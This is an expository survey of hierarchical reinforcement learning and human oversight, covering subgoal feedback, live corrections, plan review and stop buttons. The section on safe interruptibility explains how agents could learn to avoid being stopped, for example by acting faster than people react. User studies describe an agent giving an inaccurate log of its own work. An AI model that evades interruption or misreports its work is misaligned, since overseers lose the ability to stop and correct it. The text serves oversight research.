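The agent needs good subgoals from the start. Yan and Lipton compare the agent with the best policy that uses the subgoals it was given, so if none of them involves the serving hatch, feedback won't lead the robot there. Developers who have several sets of subgoals can let the agent learn which works best, but someone still has to supply those sets. The agent must also be able to reach each subgoal with certainty, which is a strong assumption for a robot in a real kitchen.

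The other main assumption is that people judge reliably below the length limit, but short tasks can also be hard to judge. For example, a two-second grasp can be hard to assess if the robot's hand hides a crack in the mug. The results for comparisons allow for people sometimes preferring the worse of two attempts when they are similar in quality. But these results also assume that a weighted sum of known features captures people's preferences, and that instructions can persuade people to value reaching the subgoal as highly as κ requires.

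### Correcting only what went wrong

An expert can also tell an agent what to do instead of judging its attempts. Le, Jiang and colleagues studied how a hierarchy can save the expert's time in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They distinguished labelling, in which the expert gives the correct choice at each step, from inspecting, in which the expert only checks whether the agent succeeded. It is much easier to see that a robot has reached the lift than to specify every movement needed to get there.

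In their method, the expert first checks whether the whole task succeeded, and does nothing more if it did. If the mug robot failed, the expert would go through these steps:

1. Label the correct skill at each point where the robot chose one.
2. Go through the skills in order, for as long as the robot's choices were right, and inspect whether each skill succeeded.
3. For a skill that was the right choice but failed, label the correct motor commands.
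4. Stop at the first wrong choice of skill, because what the robot did after that may be irrelevant to the task.

The expert therefore doesn't teach skills that the robot has already mastered, or correct its movements in places where it should never have been.

Le and colleagues prove a bound on the cost compared with labelling every primitive action. If each label and each inspection costs one unit, the ratio is at most

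(H_h + H_h + H_l) / (H_h × H_l)

where the terms on top stand for labelling the skills, inspecting them and labelling the commands of one failed skill. With five skills of 240 commands, that is 250/1,200, or 21%. With 30 skills of 40 commands, it is 100/1,200, or 8%. These figures leave out the initial check of the whole task, which costs the same with or without a hierarchy.

The researchers tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms with lava to avoid. The agent had five subgoals: entering the next room to the north, south, east or west, or going to the target. Its success rate approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes, and it needed only a fraction of the primitive-action labels that a flat learner did. Most of those labels came early in training. Once the agent had learned to move between rooms, the expert mainly corrected its choice of room.

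In another version, the expert labelled only the skills, and the low-level policies learned by trial and error from a reward for each subgoal. This version learned to complete the first room of Montezuma's Revenge from four subgoals such as "get the key". A hierarchical agent without the expert's guidance largely failed to learn even the second subgoal. As Le and colleagues point out, the expert only has to understand the game, not be able to play it. That would suit an overseer who knows which mug they want but could not steer a robot arm.

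However, the expert had to label more skills in the maze, because the low-level policies learned slowly and the whole task kept failing in the meantime. The study also calculated the expert's effort from the length of each sequence instead of timing people at work. An expert who inspects only the final state would also approve a skill that succeeded by an unwanted route.

The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) singled out combining human guidance at the high level with trial and error at the low level as perhaps the most exciting result in this area. As a natural next step, it suggested letting people compare the outcomes of options instead of naming the correct one.

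### Comparing sequences of subgoals

*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) trains the high-level policy on comparisons between sequences of subgoals. It uses direct preference optimization, which makes a policy more likely to produce the preferred sequence without first training a separate reward model.

In HIRO, Nachum and colleagues had to correct for old experience with a subgoal becoming misleading as the low-level policy changed. Asking people to compare sequences of subgoals helps with this problem because their preferences do not depend on what the low-level policy can currently do.

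But people may prefer a sequence that the robot can't carry out. Singh and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on

V(s, g) − V*(s, g)

where V is the low-level policy's expected reward for pursuing subgoal g from state s, and V* is what the best possible low-level policy would earn. A large gap means that the robot is still bad at reaching that subgoal, so the high-level policy learns to avoid it for now. In Yan and Lipton's terms, people can judge a plan without thinking about how well the robot would execute it, and the penalty then takes the robot's current ability into account.

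The method performed up to 40% better than earlier ones in simulated navigation and object-handling tasks. However, its subgoals are target states, like HIRO's, so a person could compare them only if a display showed them as pictures or words. *MENTOR* (2024) also uses human feedback to guide the choice of subgoals.

### Naming behaviour instead of ranking it

Comparisons are less suitable when an agent is still discovering its skills. Asking whether a clip of running is better than a clip of jumping makes little sense if the agent should learn both. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person instead watches a short clip and either picks a type of behaviour, such as "running", or marks the clip as irrelevant.

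A network learns to predict these labels. Each skill is assigned a type and earns more reward the more confidently the network recognises that type. This resembles DIAYN's reward for recognisable skills, except that people supply the categories. The agent also receives rewards for exploring and for making its skills different from each other, so it can learn several ways to run.

Hussonnois and colleagues prove that the chance that a comparison is informative falls in inverse proportion to the number of types, while the chance that a label is informative stays about the same. They tested this in a circular room, where the agent had to learn to travel to between 2 and 16 sectors. With comparisons, it covered the sectors much less well once there were four or more, but it covered them all fairly evenly with labels.

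The clips that people label also have to be selected well. When the researchers picked clips at random, only 15% of clips from one of the four simulated robots and 2% from another showed useful behaviour, so people would have spent most of their time marking clips as irrelevant. The final method uses the network's predictions to find promising clips, and for every robot, more than half of the labelled clips showed relevant behaviour.

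Nearly all of these labels came from a simulated person. In the one test with real people, the researchers labelled 400 clips in about 20 minutes. They knew the task well and saw each clip as a single picture of the agent's path, so labelling videos of a household robot would probably take longer. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels, although the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time.

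Each skill has a human name from the start, which helps an overseer, but the agent can still take a bad route when it carries out the skill.

### Separate preferences for order and manner

All of these methods learn what people want from many small judgements. People can also state a preference directly, as in "alternate between mugs and plates, and keep away from the baby while you're carrying a knife". Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, turn such sentences into two reward functions:

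- **r_H(previous skill, state, skill)** covers which skill the agent should choose and in what order.
- **r_L(state, skill, action)** covers how the agent should carry out the skill.

The agent still receives its ordinary rewards for finishing the task and each skill, and these functions add to them.

A standard, flat reward r(state, action) can't express some of these preferences. Suppose the robot has to bring two mugs and two plates to a table, and the person wants it to alternate. After two trips, one mug and one plate are on the table, and the robot is standing beside it with an empty hand. It should now fetch a mug if it brought the plate last, or a plate if it brought the mug last. The state is the same in both cases, so a flat reward assigns each action the same reward in both. With r_H, the designer can give 8 points for fetching a plate after delivering a mug, and −2 for fetching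 another mug.

The same problem arises with how a skill is carried out. In one of Qian and colleagues' tests, a robot in a simulated kitchen has to stay away from a stool while fetching or putting down an egg, but not while handling an apple. The robot's hand is empty on the way to pick something up, so the reward can't differ between going for an egg and going for an apple unless it depends on which skill is running.

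These proofs depend on what the state contains. If a designer added the last delivered object and the current skill to the state, a flat reward could express both preferences. The hierarchical version includes this information automatically, but the information goes back only one skill. To express "never bring three mugs in a row", the designer would still have to add a longer memory.

### From a sentence to a trained agent

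In Qian and colleagues' method, a language model writes the reward functions as code. It receives descriptions of the task, skills and actions, along with parts of the environment's code and the person's preferences. The researchers used GPT-4o to write eight versions of each function and discarded those with errors. They trained a low-level policy with each remaining version of the low-level reward function, r_L, and kept the policies that could complete their skills. They then trained high-level policies on top of these and kept the ones that completed the whole task.

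They repeated this three times in three simulated environments, and did the same with flat rewards. The table shows the share of the remaining agents that followed a preference as well as possible. The first column is for agents that learned from the task alone.

| Preference | Task reward only | Flat reward added | Hierarchical rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
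| Rescue: avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 0% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| Household: alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Household: avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Cooking: chop tomatoes, then onions, then lettuce | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

Each percentage in the last two columns comes from at most 24 agents. The flat reward did fairly well on danger zones because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something, so the reward doesn't need the skill as an input.

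The cooking result has a different explanation from the others. Flat and hierarchical agents both followed the chopping order every time when experts wrote the rewards by hand. A flat reward can therefore express this preference, but the language model had difficulty writing one because it had to infer from grid positions which vegetable the agent was chopping. With hierarchical rewards, it could refer to the skill "chop onion". In the rescue and household tests, even the experts' flat rewards never produced the right order, while their hierarchical rewards always did.

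The code also shows how a reward can look reasonable and fail. One flat reward for the household task had to infer which object the robot had delivered last. It returned "apple" if any apple was already in the sink, so after the first apple it would return "apple" for the rest of the task. Another, for the rescue task, included a bonus for picking up the same type of object as before, but the robot could never earn it because the code set the previous type to a placeholder that matched no object. Both pieces of code ran without errors, so the automatic check would not have caught either problem.

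### Do people see the difference?

Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people online to judge the agents in the rescue and cooking tasks. The researchers excluded those who failed questions about the instructions, which left 15 for each task. Participants read the preferences, watched videos of both kinds of agent without knowing which was which, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each followed the preferences.

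| Preference | Flat reward | Hierarchical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: one type of supply at a time | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Cooking: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

People gave the two kinds of agent similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, which matches the computer's measurements. The difference in the other ratings is large for a small study, and the comparison is fairer because each person rated both kinds of agent.

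The participants judged whether agents followed preferences that the researchers had written. They did not describe their own, so the study doesn't show that someone without training could state a preference precisely enough for the language model to use. The researchers had also sorted the preferences in advance into those about order and those about manner, but someone who says "be careful with the eggs" might want the robot to carry the eggs first, carry them slowly, or both.

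The researchers also tested the method only in simulation, with skills that people had defined beforehand. They say that discovering suitable skills remains a problem. If clearing the table is a single skill, nobody can use r_H to ask the robot to clear the glasses before the plates.

Preferences about order also depend on each skill doing what its name describes. The function r_H receives the skill that the agent chose last, whether or not that skill succeeded. If "deliver the mug" ends with the mug still on the shelf, the robot can still earn the 8-point bonus for alternating when it next fetches a plate. A designer can prevent this by having r_H check the state as well, for example by giving the bonus only if there is a new mug on the table.

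## Can a person step in while the agent is acting?

Training on feedback changes what the robot will do next time, so it doesn't help an overseer who sees the robot reaching for the cracked mug now. A hierarchy gives that overseer several ways to step in, because they can override the choice of skill as well as the movement.

### What an overseer can change

Each intervention acts on a different part of the agent, either the high-level policy μ or one of the three components of an option (its initiation set I, policy π and termination condition β).

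| Intervention | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or replace the next skill | "Go to the dishwasher" instead of "open the cupboard" | One choice by μ, and nothing in the option itself |
| Forbid a skill in some states | No "carry it back" while a toddler is on the floor | I |
| Stop a running skill | "Stop" as the fingers close | β, which becomes 1 at that moment |
| Reword a subgoal | "Grasp the white mug" instead of "grasp the mug" | π, and β if the new words change what counts as finished |
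| Adjust the movement | "A bit to the left" | π, for a moment |
| Edit the rule that chooses skills | "Take the nearest clean mug" | Every later choice by μ |

A person can edit only rules they can read, like those in the symbolic version of NEXUS. Forbidding a skill doesn't stop it once it has started, because the initiation set I controls only where a skill may start. If the toddler walks in while the robot is carrying the mug, the robot will keep going unless the designer has also changed the termination condition β to end the skill in forbidden states. A ban can also leave the robot with no permitted skill, so its list of skills should include a safe one such as "wait".

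*Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) is an early proposal for this kind of intervention. In it, a simulated robot arm moves blocks. A planning program describes the scene with four terms, such as "holding" and "close", and lists the subgoals that lead to the result a person asked for. The person can read this plan before the arm moves, and can add subgoals or change their order. They can also do some of the work themselves. For example, clearing four blocks off a desk takes eight subgoals, and a person could complete two of them by putting one block in the bin.

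The hierarchical agent succeeded in 90–100% of attempts at each of eight tasks, while flat agents mostly failed. However, Prakash and colleagues did not test the interventions with people. The arm also spends a fixed number of steps on each subgoal, whether or not it succeeds.

### When an agent interrupts itself

An agent that follows every skill to its end may miss a chance to switch to a better one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) show how it can avoid this by reconsidering at each step. When the agent is running option o and reaches state s, it compares the same two values as option-critic's termination rule: Q(s, o), the return it expects if it continues, and V(s) = Σ μ(o′ | s) Q(s, o′), the return it expects if it chooses again.

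The agent may end option o early in state s if the expected return from continuing it, Q(s, o), is less than the expected return from choosing a new option under its current policy, V(s). By the interruption theorem, ending options this way never lowers the expected return from any state, and raises it from every state where the agent has some chance of reaching such an interruption.

This is because a single interruption leaves everything before it unchanged and raises the agent's expected return from that point on from Q to the larger V. Interrupting once and then returning to the old policy is therefore an improvement. Applying the same argument to each later choice covers all the interruptions.

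In one example, an agent crosses an open area using seven skills that each lead to a landmark. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent follows each skill to its end and 474 with interruptions. The shortest possible route takes 425. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) later extended interruption to agents that maximise their average reward per step.

The agent saves time by switching to a new subgoal before reaching the current one, but this makes it harder to follow. An overseer who reads "go to the third landmark" may see the agent turn away before it gets there. As with time limits, the display should distinguish "finished" from "interrupted". In the extreme case, the agent switches at every step, and the displayed subgoal changes too quickly to read.

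### Why an overseer's stop has no such guarantee

The theorem covers only moments when choosing again is worth more than continuing, according to the agent's own reward, but an overseer may press the button at any moment. Suppose they stop "open the cupboard" when the door is half open. That skill can start only when a closed door is within reach, so the robot can't resume it. If continuing was worth 0.9 and the best available skill is worth 0.6, the stop has lowered the expected return by 0.3.

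Stopping a skill may achieve nothing if the robot can resume it. If the overseer halts "grasp the mug" just before the fingers close, the hand is still empty and the cracked mug is still within reach, so the robot may choose the same skill again. The overseer usually has to follow the stop by choosing a different skill for the robot or banning the one that was stopped.

An overseer can be right to step in even when doing so lowers the return. If the reward ignores cracks, the robot's estimates will favour the cracked mug whenever it is nearest. People most need a stop button when the reward leaves out something they care about, and in those cases they can't use a guarantee about that reward to decide whether to press it.

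### How late can a correction be?

The mug robot's skills last 24 seconds on average, so an overseer who reviews its work only between skills can catch a problem up to 24 seconds late in a skill of average length, and up to 40 seconds late in "go to the kitchen". The table shows the delay between a problem arising at a random moment and the next chance to review it.

| When the overseer reviews | Reviews in two minutes | Average delay | Longest delay |
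|---|---|---|---|
| Between the five skills | 5 | 15.6 s | 40 s |
| Between 30 skills of 4 seconds | 30 | 2 s | 4 s |
| Every second | 120 | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| At every motor command | 1,200 | 0.05 s | 0.1 s |

With the five skills, the average delay is more than 12 seconds, half the average skill length of 24 seconds, because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long skill than a short one. When all skills are equally long, the number of reviews multiplied by the average delay is always 60 seconds, so halving the delay doubles the number of decisions to review.

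Very short intervals don't help a person who needs about three seconds to respond, as drivers did on average when they took back control. Approval also slows the task if the robot has to wait for it. At three seconds each, approving five skills would add 15 seconds to the two-minute task, and approving 30 would add 90 seconds.

With a stop button that works during a skill, the only delay is the person's own response time. But the person has to be watching, and a list of five skills was supposed to save them from watching constantly. A reasonable compromise is to ask for approval only before skills that are hard to undo, such as pouring tea, and to have software alert the person when something else needs their attention. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a model checks each subgoal, and a person gives a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top" only when the check fails. The system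 saves the correction in a file for that skill for reuse.

The robot also has to detect when a person steps in. *EDITH* (2026) describes a robot that uses people's gaze and their view of the scene to infer what they want. People may signal at any moment, so the robot's high-level policy keeps monitoring them while the low-level policy is still carrying out an earlier subtask.

### Correcting a robot in words

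Two systems from 2024 let people correct real robots during a task. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) added a layer of short phrases, such as "move arm forward", between the task and the motor commands. A program produced more than 2,500 of these phrases from recordings of the robot's movements. The robot can display its current phrase, and a person can press a key and type a different one. The system then prompts the person at regular intervals to keep the correction, change it or return control to the robot.

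The phrases describe parts of a skill, so an overseer can learn from them how the arm is moving but not why. The same phrase can also produce different movements. Given "move arm forward", the robot tilted its arm towards a napkin dispenser in one task and turned its gripper to avoid a cereal dispenser in another.

With live corrections, the robot succeeded in nearly all attempts at eight difficult tasks. The team then retrained the part that chooses phrases on 30 corrected episodes per task, and the robot's success rate without help rose from 40% to 63%. They also trained a flat robot on the same number of episodes in which a person had steered it by remote control. Its success rate fell from 25% to 13%, perhaps because the person's movements were too different from those it had learned. The comparison covers only one round of corrections, and flat robots might do better with more.

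*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used longer commands. Its two-armed robot packed a bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned a plate, choosing a new command every four seconds, the average length of a skill. A person could say "stop" and then give a command such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which replaced the robot's own choice and went straight to the low-level policy. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research.

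Live corrections raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and its stage. The team also trained the high-level policy to imitate the corrections, including the two seconds before each one to allow for human reaction time. Afterwards, the robot's success rates without help were 15 to 45 points higher than before, and it began to give itself commands such as "open the gripper wider". The robot was still far from perfect when a person chose the commands, so even an overseer who knows exactly what should happen depends on a low-level policy that can do it.

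In Hi Robot, the 2025 system that makes sandwiches to order, a person's words go to the high-level policy. This lets the robot respond to remarks that aren't commands. When a person said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down. After telling the robot to "leave it alone", a person can signal that it may return to its earlier task. Shi, Ichter and colleagues trained a version without the separate high level on the same examples of requests and interruptions, and it had trouble with changes during a task. The high level therefore seems to help with corrections, beyond what the extra training data adds.

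The drawback is that the high-level policy can misunderstand or ignore the person. A version without the generated example conversations ignored remarks such as "this is not trash". A direct override like the one in Yell At Your Robot is safer for an emergency stop.

People can still help more recent robots in this way. According to Physical Intelligence, its π0.7 robot completed only part of its air-fryer task until a person coached it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that subgoals expressed in words allow such corrections, but that the system also needs feedback from the robot's actions to detect when the words and movements don't match.

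### When the robot is already doing the wrong thing

Even if a robot interprets a correction correctly, it may be unable to follow it from its current position. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with two robot policies. After the robot had carried out three short batches of movements for one task, the user changed either the whole task or the object to fetch. In one condition, the robot only received the new instruction. In the other, it first reversed its movements with its gripper open, then started again.

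| Policy and change | New instruction only | Reverse first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, new task | 7% | 91% |
| Fast-WAM, new object | 71% | 100% |
| Cosmos Policy, new task | 20% | 100% |
| Cosmos Policy, new object | 47% | 100% |

The policies had learned each task from its usual starting position, so a half-finished wrong task left them in situations they had not practised. This is another reason to correct the choice of skill early. Reversing isn't always possible, since it can't repair a broken glass, and a robot that opened its gripper while holding the wrong mug would drop it. The reviewer in these experiments was also an AI model, and the robot stood still for about eight seconds during each check.

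Even correct advice about movement can make a robot less successful. In another test, a small constant error pushed the arm off course, and adding advice such as "push right, slightly" to the instruction lowered Fast-WAM's success rate from 42% to 16%. Without training on such advice, the policy moved the same way when the advice was reversed, so it was reacting to the extra text but not to its meaning. After the team trained the part that controls movement to read such advice, the success rate was 84%. A robot that follows "pick up the milk" may therefore not follow "a bit to the left".

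*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) avoids this problem by turning the sentence into numbers. "Move left" adds a fixed offset to the robot's actions for a short time (0.2 or 0.5 seconds in two examples), and then the policy continues without it. The skill keeps running throughout, as in several methods that the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes.

Someone also has to decide when to stop advising the robot and take control. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model supervises the robot and first rewords the instruction, for example by naming the colour of the tool. The model may take over for a limited time after two confirmed physical failures at the same stage, such as two missed grasps, or sooner if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or grasps the wrong object. A human overseer could use the same rule.

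### Will the agent learn to avoid being stopped?

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that people often take over when a robot makes a mistake, and that developers use these interventions as training data. A robot that imitates the corrections learns what the person wanted, but an agent that learns from reward might learn to avoid the person.

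*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out. A robot can also learn to seek interruptions. If an overseer stops the mug robot whenever it reaches for the cracked mug and hands it a good one, the robot may learn to reach for the cracked mug.

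"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than a feature of its environment. The paper describes interruptions with a triple ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩ that resembles an option. I is the probability that a situation calls for an interruption, θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect, and π_INT is the policy the agent must follow during it, such as standing still. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

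Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. After each action, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, even if the agent then takes a different one. This makes it an off-policy method, one that can learn about the best policy while following another. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including any action forced by an interruption.

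For the warehouse robot standing outside, leaving aside discounting and later rewards, the estimates would be:

| Method | Value it uses for being outside | Preferred job |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1, the value of carrying a box | Carrying |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | Sorting |
| Safe Sarsa | Close to 1, because it uses the action its own policy would have chosen | Carrying |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, their modified version of Sarsa, are safely interruptible under certain conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. The agent can't keep exploring this way if people always interrupt it in the same place, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to stay below 1 during learning and approach 1 over time.

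The stop button is therefore not fully reliable at first. One schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten commands a second, the robot would still follow its own policy in about 7% of the steps in which it should obey the interruption. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the robot less chance to explore the situations in which people stop it.

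The proofs also assume that the reward is correct. If the reward doesn't account for cracks, a safely interruptible robot will keep reaching for the cracked mug however often someone stops it, because it learns nothing from being stopped. An overseer would want it to learn that cracked mugs are bad without learning to avoid the button. Imitating corrections can teach it to avoid cracked mugs, but these proofs don't cover agents that learn this way. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, such as methods that adjust a policy directly, as option-critic does.

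### What if the interruption falls on a skill?

The proofs concern agents that choose one primitive action at a time. A high-level policy that chooses skills can lose Q-learning's protection. When a skill ends after k steps in state s′, the agent moves its estimate of the skill's value towards r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′). The maximum removes the effect of an interruption on the next choice, but s′ is still the state where the overseer stopped the skill, so the interruption can still change the estimate.

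Suppose "open the cupboard" leads to a state worth 0.9 if the robot finishes, and to a half-open door worth 0.6 if someone stops it. If people stop it half the time, the estimated value of "open the cupboard" will settle at about 0.75, ignoring discounting and any reward on the way. If getting a mug from the dishwasher is worth 0.8, the robot will start to avoid the cupboard, even though it uses Q-learning.

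Leaving the interrupted runs out of the training data can introduce a bias of its own, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If the overseer stops the robot whenever a glass is behind the cupboard door, the remaining runs will make opening the cupboard look safer than it is.

A more promising approach is to learn from each step within a skill. For this, Sutton and colleagues use the target

r + γ[(1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)]

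where r is now the reward for a single step. At the half-open door, the skill's own β is 0, so the target uses 0.9, the value of continuing. The stop has no effect on this estimate as long as the update uses the skill's own β and leaves out whatever the robot does during the interruption. Sutton and colleagues designed the method to learn more from the same experience. Neither their work nor Orseau and Armstrong's proves that it makes a hierarchical agent safely interruptible, so the question remains open here.

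An agent that is still learning its skills may also learn to avoid interruption. A low-level policy that earns reward only for reaching its subgoal gets nothing when someone stops it, so it may learn to grasp the mug faster than a person can react. If people step in only between skills, an agent that learns its own termination conditions may find that longer skills earn more reward, because they give people fewer chances to intervene.

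## Does the approach carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent works on a computer rather than in a kitchen. It uses a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text makes tool calls, which are requests that other software carries out, such as "delete this message". Suppose someone asks the agent to tidy their inbox, and it plans to archive the newsletters, file the receipts and draft replies. An overseer can read this plan as easily as the mug robot's five skills, and nobody had to design a special language for it, though the mechanisms behind the plan are less similar to the robot's.

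### Matching the parts

| Part of the hierarchy | Closest match in a language-model agent | Example in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | The model when it writes a plan or delegates a task | Choosing "archive the newsletters" |
| Option | A skill file, a tool routine or a sub-agent | Instructions for handling newsletters |
| Initiation set I | A note on when the skill applies | "Use for bulk mail" |
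| The option's policy π | The same model following the instructions, or another model | Searching for messages and moving them |
| Termination condition β | Often only the model's own judgement that it has finished | "All newsletters archived" |
| Primitive action | A token or a tool call | Moving one message |

A skill file is a text file of instructions that the model reads when it needs them. A sub-agent is another model, or a separate run of the same one, that receives a task and returns a result. Tokens are the smallest actions, but they change nothing outside the model until they form a tool call, so tool calls matter more to an overseer.

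The approach carries over well to sub-agents but poorly to skill files. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) describes a system in which a single agent works through numbered folders, one for each stage of a job. The folders hold plain-text instructions, style guides and skill files. Anyone with a text editor can read them, reorder the stages or correct the output of one stage before the next begins. But a skill file contains neither a learned policy nor a rule for when the skill ends. The agent's behavior depends on how the model interprets the instructions, so replacing the model may change the skill even if the file stays the same.

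The same model also often does both the high-level planning and the low-level acting, as in Black and colleagues' robot. That robot moves according to its current subtask, but a language-model agent usually has the request, the plan and the results so far in its context, so it can act on the request and ignore its own plan. The proofs about options in earlier sections assume a defined policy and a defined ending, so they don't automatically apply to such an agent.

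### Learning which skill to call

Some developers do train language models to choose among named skills by reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, trained a small model, the orchestrator, to answer questions about images such as charts, medical scans and geometry diagrams. At each turn the orchestrator writes some reasoning and then either gives its final answer or makes a call

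a = (m, s, z)

where m is one of five expert models, s is one of five skills, such as "Chart Problem Solver", and z is a question in words. This gives 25 combinations of model and skill. The orchestrator has at most four turns, and the expert models stay frozen.

Nobody labels the right skill for each question. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 1 if the orchestrator breaks the format, for example by naming a skill that doesn't exist. The orchestrator tries each question eight times, and training compares the attempts:

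A = (R − R̄) / σ

Here R is an attempt's reward, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all eight attempts. If two attempts are correct and six are wrong, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the calls in the successful attempts more likely.

The trained system averaged 70.1% on ten tests, up from 52.7% before training. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models from 2025, scored 69.3% and 68.7%. Removing the skills lowered the system's average by 2.7 points, while keeping the skills but removing the expert models lowered it by 12.1. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right expert, so an overseer should read the expert's name at least as carefully as the skill's.

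The log shows the orchestrator's reasoning, the chosen expert and skill, the question, the expert's reply and the final answer, which is far more than the option index an option-critic agent provides. However, the five skills lead to eight finer ones, and keyword matching or an expert model selects among these rather than the orchestrator. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a skill's name suits the question. If "Geometric Problem Solver" happened to help with charts, training would favour it for charts. Freezing the experts keeps the way they respond to the orchestrator stable, as it did for Ahuja and colleagues' low-level policy, but the orchestrator had no imitation loss to keep it close to ordinary usage.

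The list of skills can also grow. The researchers added two experts and four skills without retraining the orchestrator, and its average score on four further tests rose from 52.7% to 59.5%. Wu, Zhai and colleagues also mention agents such as AutoSkill, which develop new skills from experience. An overseer of such an agent would have to keep checking the names of new skills that perhaps nobody outside the agent has tested.

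### Do people notice a bad plan?

Many agents show their plan to the user before they act. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested how much this helps, with 248 people. Their agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. It worked on six simulated tasks, including currency trades, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan and turned each main step into one tool call. One group could edit the plan, one could approve or replace each call during execution, one could do both, and one could only watch.

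Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. The share who judged correctly was 75–97% for the correct plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3–27% for the flawed ones. Participants mostly trusted whatever they read, and being able to edit the plan did not improve their judgement.

Editing did help with one flaw. The plan for the currency task put two trades into a single step, and because each step became one tool call, the agent never made the second trade. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit it. But people also damaged correct plans. In the alarm-setting task, success fell from 89–95% to 75–82% when people could edit.

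Stepping in during execution helped most on the trip task, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could correct individual calls. Averaged over all six tasks, no group did significantly better than the others, and taking part increased people's mental load and lowered their confidence.

The agent also failed in about a third of the cases where its plan was fully correct, usually because it filled in a wrong detail or made a call that didn't work. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but their plans are probably also more convincing, which would make the remaining flaws harder to spot.

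### Reviewing the steps afterwards

People often leave an agent to work and come back later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants had the agent's full log of steps and screenshots. They asked it to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of these attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three people noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

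The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks:

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Of the three summaries, the flowchart is the most like a list of skill names, and it was the worst at exposing errors. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The best summary listed what had to be true of the result, much as a termination condition does. This is weak evidence against the idea that readable steps are enough. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

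In the third study, the researchers linked a list of requirements to the full log. People judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% for the ordinary log, which is not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete also got a tick.

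### Rules for actions

An overseer can also restrict what an agent does instead of reviewing everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three kinds of oversight among 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and another had a model review the actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

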